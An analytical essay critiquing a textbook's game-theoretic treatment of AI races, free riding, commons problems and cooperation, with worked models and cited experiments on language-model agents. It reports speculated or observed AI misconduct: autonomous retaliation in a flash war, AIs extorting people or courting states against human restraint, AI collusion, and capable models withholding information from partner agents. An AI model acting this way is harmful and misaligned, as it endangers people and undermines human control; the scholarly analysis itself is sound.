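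Hendrycks also warns that the risk would build up over several races. If each race carried an independent 33% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be 30% after three races and less than 2% after ten. Even a 5% risk per race would leave only a 60% chance after ten. But companies that foresee later races have a reason to accept less risk in the first one, since a later catastrophe could destroy whatever they win.

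Real competitors may also take more risk than rational ones. Dafoe mentions auctions in which inexperienced bidders pay far more than the prize is worth, and leaders who would rather run a risk than lose face. Each company may believe that it is the careful one, and so respond to recklessness it only imagines in its rivals. Hendrycks adds that competition may favour companies that underestimate the danger. These are good reasons to distrust the 33% figure, but they don't provide a better one.

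### The security dilemma

Hendrycks uses the security dilemma to explain military races. In this dilemma, one state's defensive build-up makes other states less safe, so they build up too. In his example, two countries watch each other's forces. When one sees that the other has more advanced weapons, it builds up to match them, and the other responds in turn. Neither wants a war, but both end up with more weapons and a higher risk of accidents.

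Suppose two countries each rate outcomes only by their own safety: 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for being the only one armed, 2 for both being armed and 0 for being the only one unarmed. Each will hold back if it thinks the other is more than 67% likely to do the same. This is a Stag Hunt, so fear alone can start the arms race. Hendrycks instead compares the Cold War to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Chapter 7 cites a 1950 article by the political scientist John Herz. The better-known analysis of the security dilemma is Robert Jervis's from 1978, which Hendrycks cites only in Chapter 1. Jervis explained that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier, a country can protect itself without threatening its neighbours much. If countries can tell the weapons apart, a peaceful country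 can show its intentions by buying only defensive ones. The dilemma is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the weapons look the same.

AI may well meet the second of these dangerous conditions. As Dafoe points out, its military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones, and a cyberweapon is harder to detect than a nuclear test. An inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal the inspected country's weaknesses. It is uncertain whether AI meets the first condition, at least in cyberwarfare. Hendrycks writes that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more there.

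Dafoe also notes that once a country could retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads added little to its power, while further advances in AI may keep adding to a country's power. The nuclear race therefore had a point at which a country could stop without much disadvantage, but Hendrycks treats the two races as the same process.

The security dilemma does not settle whether a faster race is more dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes arguments on both sides. Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, so faster development could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage argues that fast development is already making developers cut corners, which could lead to accidents, misuse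 or war. The two arguments concern different dangers and can both be right, since faster development could shorten the period in which states misjudge each other but also leave less time for testing.

### Which game is an AI race?

Hendrycks describes similar races as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of Chicken, an auction and a security dilemma. What competitors fear most differs between these models. He writes that companies race to avoid being the only one to cooperate, which is the worst outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his next paragraph he compares the same race to Chicken, in which the worst outcome is that neither side gives way.

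In a simple model, two companies compete for a prize worth 1, and each can be careful or cut corners. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it wins but creates a 10% risk of a catastrophe that cancels the prize and harms both companies. The table shows how the game changes with the risk of catastrophe when both cut corners and with the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the prize's value.

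| Risk if both cut corners | Harm from catastrophe | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a careless rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | Cut corners | Cut corners | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 40% | 2 | Cut corners | Be careful | Chicken |
| 12% | 10 | Be careful | Cut corners | Stag Hunt |
| 20% | 10 | Be careful | Be careful | No dilemma |

A company gains by cutting corners against a careful rival only if a catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as winning is good. Against a careless rival, its best choice depends on how much danger it would add. If two careless companies are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because each rushes the other, the race is Chicken for some levels of harm. If one careless company already creates most of the danger, a second has little reason to be careful, and the race can be a Stag Hunt. Hendrycks assumes that a catastrophe is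 exactly as bad as winning is good, which makes this race a Prisoner's Dilemma unless the risk from two careless companies exceeds 40%.

The remedies differ too. In the Stag Hunt, credible inspections could give companies the reassurance they need to cooperate, while a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma requires enforcement. In Chicken, reassurance can make things worse, since a company that is sure its rival will give way has an incentive to press on.

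Commitments are also dangerous in Chicken. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do it, they crash. Hendrycks writes that states may automate retaliation to show their commitment to it, which carries the same danger. The effect of a penalty for cutting corners depends less on which game is being played. In the table's examples, a fine that is certain to be imposed and equal to a third of the prize would make care the best choice in every row.

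*Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts the race closer to the last two rows. The paper argues that racing creates more catastrophic risk than its supporters think and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, so racing is in nobody's interest. But this conclusion rests partly on comparing racing with cooperation, and no state can cooperate alone. If a state would still race against a rival that is racing, the game is a Stag Hunt, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, even though mutual restraint is better for everyone.

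### When more knowledge and more rivals add risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early race model in which every assumption is explicit. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

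If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. When teams know their own skill, the weaker ones take more risk. When they know everyone's, the leader gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the second team. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

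| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of skill usually raises the risk here because teams can then see when cutting corners could decide the race. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the risk is lower when everyone's skill is public (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%). Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill is private and matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

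These results concern knowledge of teams' skill, not of their precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can reward a rival for caution or punish it for recklessness. Dafoe expects mutual restraint to be harder when competitors cannot see each other's risky behaviour. A regulator could therefore have good reason to publish whether companies completed their safety tests, but not how close they are to a breakthrough.

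Another family of models confines the danger to the developers who take the risk. In *To regulate or not*, a 2019 analysis of races for AI supremacy, safe developers pay an extra cost, unsafe ones move faster, and only the unsafe ones risk a disaster. This is a better description of a product failure that ruins one company than of a catastrophe that harms everyone, so it leaves out the main danger in Hendrycks's model.

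*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race as a game played by people and language models. In each round, a company moves one step if it plays safe, at a cost, or one and a half steps if it doesn't. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The leader takes the prize but may suffer a setback, which becomes more likely with each unsafe choice it has made. A single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe. According to the paper's full title, advanced language models adopted more extreme policies than people did.

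*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports another 2026 experiment, in which people developed less safely when they fell behind. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take more risk when they know their own skill. It also suggests that a race may be most dangerous when a previously careful company starts to lose.

### How fast competing companies go

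In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the speed of a race between three companies. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Faster progress raises a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make each new system safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

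In Gan's model, the competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts how strongly speed affects the chance of winning until the companies choose to go that fast. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the companies would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. These two figures are the model's results, and they depend on its assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk.

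Companies in this model race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in risk. Removing it second would close less, because removing the other cause would already have closed part of the gap. The average over both orders is 65%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25% chance, the average falls to 44%.

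Devoting more computing power to safety reduces the risk much less than slowing down does. At full speed, the companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety. Requiring all of them to devote 25% would lower the risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

Gan also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous. If the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies, each one races harder as more join. If every new company adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. This contradicts the 1/(*n* + 1) rule from the break-even calculation, which assumes that companies jointly accept or reject a level of risk and that none can gain an advantage by raising it.

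The model gives another reason to distinguish between kinds of information. If every company published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are but cannot use that skill, so the knowledge only intensifies competition. Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace, the reverse of the 2013 result.

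A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every company, because its rivals slow down less than it does. In a Stag Hunt they might match its restraint, but in Chicken they would take advantage of it. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

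## Free riding among many actors

In Gan's model, companies race partly because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Hendrycks treats this as a general problem when he moves from pairs of players to groups. His first example is a group project in which some members free ride, sharing in the benefit while leaving the work to others. *Collective Action Problems* gives a member's payoffs as follows, where *b* is the member's share of the benefit when everyone else contributes and *c* is the cost of contributing.

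| | Everyone else contributes | Nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| You free ride | *b* | 0 |

A free rider is better off by *c* in both columns, so free riding is the dominant strategy. If *b* is greater than *c*, everyone would still prefer that all contribute. In the table, you get *b* from the others whether or not you contribute, so your own contribution brings you nothing. Hendrycks explains that he means small contributions. This assumption suits a voter among millions, but it suits AI companies less well because only a few develop the most advanced AI.

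### Group size and shares

Suppose that each laboratory in a group can pay 1 for safety research that is worth 3 in total, and that all the laboratories share this benefit equally. The payoffs then depend on how many there are:

| Laboratories | Return on own payment | If all contribute | Lone free rider | Lone contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
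| 100 | 0.03 | 2 | 2.97 | −0.97 |

With two laboratories, each gets back more than it contributes, so contributing is dominant and there is no dilemma. With three, each is indifferent between contributing and not. Free riding becomes dominant only with four or more, and Hendrycks's table describes only the limit of a very large group. The same point applies to his COVID-19 example, in which he calls violating health measures the dominant strategy. A vaccine also protects the person who takes it, and for many people that protection alone is worth the trouble.

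Equal division of the benefit is an assumption too. Sharing knowledge of how to prevent an accident doesn't use it up, as dividing money does. Suppose instead that each payment brings 0.3 to every laboratory, however many there are. Two laboratories then have no reason to pay, even if both do, because each would get back only 0.6, less than it paid. Ten laboratories face a dilemma, and adding more increases the waste but doesn't make free riding more tempting. Unequal shares can also end the dilemma. A laboratory that receives 40% of a benefit of 3 gets back 1.2, more than it pays, so it will fund the research alone while the others ride free.

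In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest unless they can coerce their members or reward them individually. He thought a small group may succeed if one member gains enough to provide the shared benefit itself. Hendrycks's table includes the point about large groups but omits the one about small groups, which may matter more for AI.

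Hendrycks also writes that the ratio of defectors to cooperators can affect how much people cooperate. It can't in his table, because free riding is better by *c* whatever the others do, but it matters if the benefit has a threshold. Suppose a safety standard costs each adopter 1 and gives all ten laboratories a benefit of 3 each, but only if at least seven adopt it. A laboratory that expects exactly six others to adopt gains 2 by joining them. If it expects any other number, it loses 1 by adopting. It is then an equilibrium for no laboratory to adopt, and also for exactly seven to adopt.

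He describes collective action problems as repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with many prisoners, and says that cooperation can be even harder to achieve than with two. The payoffs explain little of the difficulty. If one of the ten laboratories in the first example stops paying, it gains 0.7 at once but loses 2 in every later round if the others stop too. Paying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 26%, and this threshold rises only to 33% even in an enormous group. Punishment is the harder part, because the others have to notice who stopped, and when they stop paying in response, they hurt one another as well as the culprit.

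### Coercion and the commons

Shared resources create a similar problem, in which people overuse the resource rather than free ride. The biologist Garrett Hardin illustrated it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole profit but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman adds animals until the pasture fails. Hendrycks gives the example of people cutting down rainforests until the forests can no longer recover.

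He offers two remedies for collective action problems. *Mutual coercion* works through social norms and reputation, as when people disapprove of short flights. *External coercion* works through laws and sanctions, such as a fuel tax. For the ten laboratories, either would work if it lowered the payoff from free riding by more than 0.7. But disapproval and inspection take effort that each member would rather leave to the others, so members can free ride on enforcement too.

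Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" included taxes and parking fines that the majority accepts. Hendrycks instead puts laws in the external category, and so overlooks groups that make binding rules for themselves.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Such a rule is easy to check. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the wider finding that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, penalties that start small and grow, and governance at several levels.

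Hendrycks does not use this evidence in his discussion of collective action or mention Ostrom, Olson, or Hardin there. The website's further reading for *Collective Action Problems* also omits all three. Ostrom's cases would have qualified his warning that bad equilibria can be "exceedingly difficult" to escape, though they don't transfer easily to AI. Villagers can count cows and know who owns them, while AI companies can hide much of what they do. New companies can also enter the race, and most of the people AI companies endanger have no vote in any agreement between them.

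### Flash war

Hendrycks extends the security dilemma to many states to explain how they might stumble into a *flash war*, a war that AI systems start and escalate before people can intervene. The argument has five premises:

1. Fear of their rivals leads several states to let AI systems retaliate without human approval.
2. One of these systems mistakes something harmless for an attack and responds with force.
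3. Systems in the targeted states detect a real attack and respond in turn.
4. The exchange escalates faster than people can stop it.
5. The systems control weapons of mass destruction.

He adds that requiring human approval may not help much, since soldiers would have to disobey the AI system's instructions to stop the war.

Only the first premise concerns collective action. The others concern engineering and military procedure, and they determine how large the danger is. Suppose five states each run a system with a 1% chance per year of responding to a false alarm. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten years is 39%. Whether an error leads to war depends on how other states respond. If each response has a 50% chance of provoking another, an exchange averages two responses. If the chance is 90%, it averages ten. A delay before responding or a second, independent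 sensor could therefore greatly reduce the danger without disarming anyone. Each state also has a selfish reason to install these safeguards, because it would itself be fighting in the accidental war.

Hendrycks argues that a state that arms itself is free riding on the restraint of others. But he then suggests that states could encourage each other to regulate AI by signalling their willingness to do so at home. If free riding were the dominant strategy, this signal would achieve nothing, so his advice makes sense only if the arms race is a Stag Hunt.

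### Who loses in an autonomous economy?

His second catastrophe is slower. In an *autonomous economy*, people can no longer steer economic life or step in when it goes wrong. This argument also has five premises:

1. AI systems outperform the average person in more and more jobs, up to executive decisions.
2. Each company gains by automating those jobs, whatever its rivals do.
3. Companies come to depend on AI, so each round of automation is harder to reverse.
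4. People eventually lose the ability to steer the economy.
5. The economy then harms them, either because the AI agents have bad goals or because their interactions produce results that nobody wants.

Hendrycks can call this a collective action problem among companies only if he also assumes that the companies would all prefer to avoid the outcome. His example of two rival shopkeepers shows why. Suppose each sells 50 items that cost 6 to supply. At a price of 10, each makes a profit of 200. If competition pushes the price down to 8, each makes 100, and the customers together save 200. Low prices are a bad equilibrium for the shopkeepers, but "cooperating" would mean running a cartel against their customers. Hendrycks notes that he is ignoring the customers' interests.

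Automation could leave out the workers in the same way, except that competition would hurt them instead of helping them. If companies profit from automating together while workers bear the losses, the companies face no dilemma, and helping the companies coordinate would not help the workers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a case in which companies automate more than they want as a group. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products. A company that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, but the worker's lost spending reduces every company's sales.

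Suppose a worker earns 100 and an AI system can do the job for 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. The paper uses these two proportions in its illustrations. If one of seven companies automates the job, it saves 30 and bears a one-seventh share of the lost sales, or 5, so it gains 25. If all seven do the same, each saves 30 per job but loses 35 in sales. A monopoly would keep the worker because it would bear the whole loss of 35.

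This is a Prisoner's Dilemma among companies, but only if AI is fairly expensive. If the AI system costs only 30, another of the paper's illustrative figures, automating a job saves 70 and still removes only 35 in sales. The companies then gain by automating together, while the worker still loses 70.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still find a dilemma at this lower price because they also assume that each further job is harder to automate than the last. Companies in a highly competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. More productive AI can widen this gap, since each company also hopes to take customers from its rivals. The gap disappears if AI becomes so cheap and easy to use that automating everything would maximise their joint profit, but this is also when workers are harmed most.

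The paper compares six policies, and only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the companies' incentives. In the example with seven companies, the tax would be 30, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. A universal basic income would support workers without changing what a company gains by automating. A voluntary agreement would fail because each company could profit by breaking it. In Hendrycks's terms, this dilemma calls for external coercion. The tax is set only to maximize the companies' joint profit, so a government that also cared about workers would restrain automation further.

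The model covers one industry in one period, and in its basic version owners spend none of their profits in that industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large enough to test it. If displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough, the effect may stay too small to detect.

A shortage of customers is also different from a loss of human control, which Hendrycks fears most. Owners would presumably suffer from losing control too, but they are a small part of humanity. Suppose full automation brings the owners a total gain of 1 and the loss of control causes a total harm of 5. If the owners bear less than 20% of the harm, they will go ahead even if they can make a binding agreement to stop.

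*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, deals more directly with the loss of control. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The argument does not assume that companies regret what they are doing, so it also applies when the harm falls mainly on others. It also casts doubt on external coercion as a remedy, because a state that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, make their case in words and do not derive how far the process would go.

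### Language models in charge of a commons

Hendrycks warns that people cannot solve commons problems by putting AI systems in charge, because the systems will "inherit the same incentive structure". They would inherit it almost by definition if each system worked for one of the original competitors. But they may not act on those incentives, and researchers have begun to test whether language models do.

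*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a fishing lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the stock left after each harvest doubles, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The researchers also ran equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. The agents could talk after each harvest, and their instructions favoured neither greed nor restraint. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but it kept the resource going for the full year in only 53% of runs, and most models never did.

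Incentives alone don't explain these failures. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, while those that fish sustainably get 120 over the year. Selfish agents who thought ahead could have kept to the limit for fear that overfishing would lead the others to do the same. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch also made the fish last longer. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone exceeded the limit added four months to the average survival time. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33% when a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, which fits Hendrycks's warning better.

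Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues separated selfishness from short-sightedness. Four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each had instructions to protect its own supply, and they couldn't communicate. All three models tested preserved the reserve, or very nearly did, when it could refill as fast as they needed electricity. When their needs exceeded the fastest possible refill by 20%, they practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, though they could have saved it by using less. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of a run, so the agents had damaged their own supply.

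The researchers then estimated what purely selfish players would do, assuming they used only simple, fixed strategies. Players who valued each round 5% less than the one before kept the reserve going, while those who valued each round 10% less drained it, much as the models had. Hendrycks writes that rational agents have an incentive to take more than a sustainable amount of a shared resource, but in this game that holds only if they are impatient. More reasoning effort greatly reduced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's overuse but did not help the other two models.

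In public-goods games, agents contribute to a shared pool instead of taking from it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round. Each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without these powers. The tokens in a group's pool grew by 60% and were then split equally among its members, so in a group of seven, a contributor got back 0.23 tokens for each token it put in. The instructions set no goal. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

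| Players | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper's title attributes their free riding to reasoning, but a test of another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave mixed results. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, but so did the share of free riders, from 7% to 30%. Differences in training could explain the gap between models equally well. All the models faced the same incentives, so inherited incentives cannot explain why one contributed more than three times as much as another.

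The models behave more alike when given a selfish goal. In a three-player public-goods game, one of four games that Tewolde and colleagues used, the newer models also nearly always rode free in single rounds. The study also gives some evidence on Hendrycks's two remedies. To let reputation work, the researchers showed the models what their partners, and those partners' earlier partners, had done in the past three rounds. This raised the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved from 7% to only 23%, while contracts with binding payments raised it to 80%.

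In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules, as Ostrom's villagers did. Five agents shared a lake and could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. A run was a success if it lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. When the lake could feed everyone, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, though Rehm made several such comparisons, so this increase could be due to chance. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five, the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but they passed only 1.6% of the bills when a preview named the victim. A common treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of those eleven successful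 runs.

Models can also fail to cooperate even when they gain nothing by withholding help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information that other agents needed, and small rewards for sharing improved cooperation among these models. Other models had trouble with the task itself, and explicit rules for exchanging information roughly doubled their performance.

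## Five ways cooperation arises, and how each can backfire

Hendrycks worries that AI agents might fail to cooperate, but also that they might cooperate very well with one another and leave people worse off. He describes five mechanisms that sustain cooperation among animals and people, imagines each at work among AI systems, and names a way it could backfire.

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derives a simple condition for four of the five mechanisms. In his basic game, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give another player a benefit *b*, and a defector does neither. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, so natural selection favours defection unless some mechanism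 changes the payoffs.

| Mechanism | Condition for cooperation | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | Hendrycks's AI example | Danger he names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of meeting the same partner again | *w* above 33% | Agents that meet often share resources | AIs prefer AIs to people |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* above 33% | Agents score each other's conduct | Extortion and ruthless reputations |
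| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | *n* below 2*m* | Companies run by AIs compete | Hostility to outsiders |
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness | *r* above 33% | Backups and variants share computing power | Nepotism |
| Institutions | None given | None given | Laws slow AI races, or AIs police other AIs | Corruption and collusion |

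Nowak's fifth mechanism is network reciprocity, in which cooperators survive by clustering together. If individuals deal only with their neighbours, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the average number of neighbours, so in this example they must have fewer than three on average. Hendrycks replaces this mechanism with institutions. *Human cooperation*, a later review of the evidence on people, includes a spatial mechanism among its five but not institutions.

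The omission matters because designers of AI systems can often decide which agents deal with each other. Under Nowak's rule, if each agent has ten fixed partners, cooperation spreads only when its benefit is more than ten times its cost. An open marketplace where any agent may meet any other has no clusters.

These conditions all describe when cooperators can survive or spread in an evolving population. Hendrycks sometimes treats them as rules for a single decision, for example when he writes that an AI will do a favour "only when" the chance of another meeting is high enough. But training may already have settled a language model's behaviour, and several of the models in the repeated games ignored the chance of another round.

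### Repeated favours

Direct reciprocity means cooperating because you expect the other party to return the favour. Its threshold of one third is the same one Alice and Bob faced in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Above the threshold, a population of cooperators can resist a few defectors, but cooperators may still fail when they are rare. If the chance of another meeting is 40%, tit-for-tat players do better than constant defectors only when they make up more than 75% of the population. If the chance is 90%, they need to make up only about 6%. Nowak also gives a stricter condition, under which natural selection helps a single cooperator's descendants take over a finite population. In this example, that condition requires the chance of another meeting to exceed 60%.

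The payoff table on page 402 of the textbook appears to contain a misprint, so readers cannot derive any of this from it. Nowak gives each of two cooperators a payoff of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*), which is the gain per round multiplied by the expected number of rounds. Hendrycks prints *b* − *c*/(1 − *w*). If the chance of another round is 50%, the correct payoff is 4 and the printed one is 1. In the printed version, cooperators get less the longer they expect to play, and exploiting a cooperator always yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one.

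Hendrycks expects AI agents that meet often to trade favours, but he doubts that they will go on trading with people. A person may need hours to return a favour that another AI system could return in seconds. In the formula, this delay lowers the benefit a person can offer. If the AI system gives up 1 unit to do a favour and the person's return is worth only 1.25 units, the chance of another meeting must exceed 80% for the favour to be worthwhile. If the return is worth less than 1 unit, the favour isn't worthwhile however likely another meeting is.

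The textbook says only that the benefit of dealing with humans "may decrease". He was more definite in the 2023 paper on natural selection, where he compared people to ravens. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens because humans gain little from it.

Economists have a standard reply, which Hendrycks does not discuss. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 100 units of planning or 20 repairs, and a person can do one unit of planning or one repair. The AI system gives up five units of planning for each repair it does, so it gains by trading the person three units of planning for one repair. The person gives up only one unit of planning to do that repair, so the person gains too, although the AI system is better at both jobs.

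Under this principle, comparative advantage, someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade. It doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earn, or that an AI system would buy from people when it could take what it wanted. At present, people can also offer more than their labour, since they control the computing power that AI systems run on.

Reciprocity could also divide people. Hendrycks imagines that, after a catastrophe, states agree to restrain autonomous AIs, and the AIs then reward any state that sides with them. Political scientists call joining the stronger side *bandwagoning*. Each state that switches makes the AIs' victory more likely, which gives the others more reason to switch.

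If restraint needs some minimum number of states, each state is in the same position as the ten laboratories with the safety standard. It gains by holding out only if its own choice decides the result. But the reward is attractive only if states believe the AIs will keep their promises after winning, when the AIs may no longer need allies.

### Reputations

Indirect reciprocity lets strangers cooperate, because someone who helps one person gains a reputation that leads others to help them later. Hendrycks gives the example of cleaner fish, which can eat the parasites on a larger fish or cheat by eating its mucus. The larger fish prefer cleaners that have treated other fish well. AI agents could likewise score each other and give more help to those with high scores.

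The textbook's payoff table for this mechanism agrees with Nowak's. Agents need to know the reputation of more than a third of those they meet, and it must still be accurate. Suppose a rating system covers 60% of agents, but owners have since replaced the model underlying half of them. Only 30% of agents then have a useful rating, which is too few. This is a practical concern because cooperation rates can change greatly from one version of a model to the next.

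Hendrycks warns that an AI system might extort people by threatening to ruin their reputations, for example by releasing private information. It might also find that a reputation for ruthlessness benefits it more than one for kindness, because others give in out of fear.

Both dangers require a way to cause harm, but a player in Nowak's model can only help or withhold help, so neither follows from it. Hendrycks supports them with examples from politics and war. They are plausible, but we can't use the condition *q* > *c*/*b* to estimate how likely they are. Reputation had a more basic weakness in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, where records of past behaviour did little to make language models cooperate.

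### Groups and copies

Group selection works through competition between groups. In Nowak's model, defectors do better than cooperators within each group, but groups with more cooperators grow faster. When a full group splits in two, another group dies out. Cooperation spreads if the advantage of cooperative groups outweighs the disadvantage of cooperators within each group.

Hendrycks imagines companies run entirely by AIs, in which the companies with the most cooperative agents win. But under the condition he quotes, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, group selection would favour cooperation in companies of 1,000 agents only if more than 500 such companies were competing. The condition is an approximation for a large number of groups. Nowak's fuller version replaces *m*, the number of groups, with *m* − 2, so with ten groups the maximum group size must be below 16 instead of 20.

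Movement between groups makes cooperation even harder. Nowak's threshold rises by the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime, so two migrants per group are enough to rule out cooperation in this example. Companies that copied agents from their rivals would accept migrants all the time. A large AI company might still have cooperative agents, but probably because its owners trained them to cooperate.

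The payoff table on page 406 appears to have another misprint. It lists the payoff for two cooperators as (*n* + *m*)(*b* + *c*), while Nowak has (*n* + *m*)(*b* − *c*). The printed version counts the cost of cooperating as a gain, so a population of cooperators seems safe from defectors no matter how high the cost is.

Hendrycks warns that group selection can foster hostility to outsiders. He cites chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own group and kill members of other groups, though he notes that biologists dispute most proposed cases of group selection. In Nowak's model, groups do not attack each other, and which group dies out is random.

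Even if competition did breed hostility, it would set one AI company against another. For AIs to unite against people, they would have to treat all AIs as their group, whichever company they worked for. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups of AIs and people unless the people added value. On that argument, the danger depends on how useful people remain, as it does with direct reciprocity.

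Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. It requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be less than the relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helping a sibling is favoured when the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so at the same cost the benefit would have to be more than 8. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks reversed this rule, writing that the ratio must be greater than the relatedness, but the textbook states it correctly.

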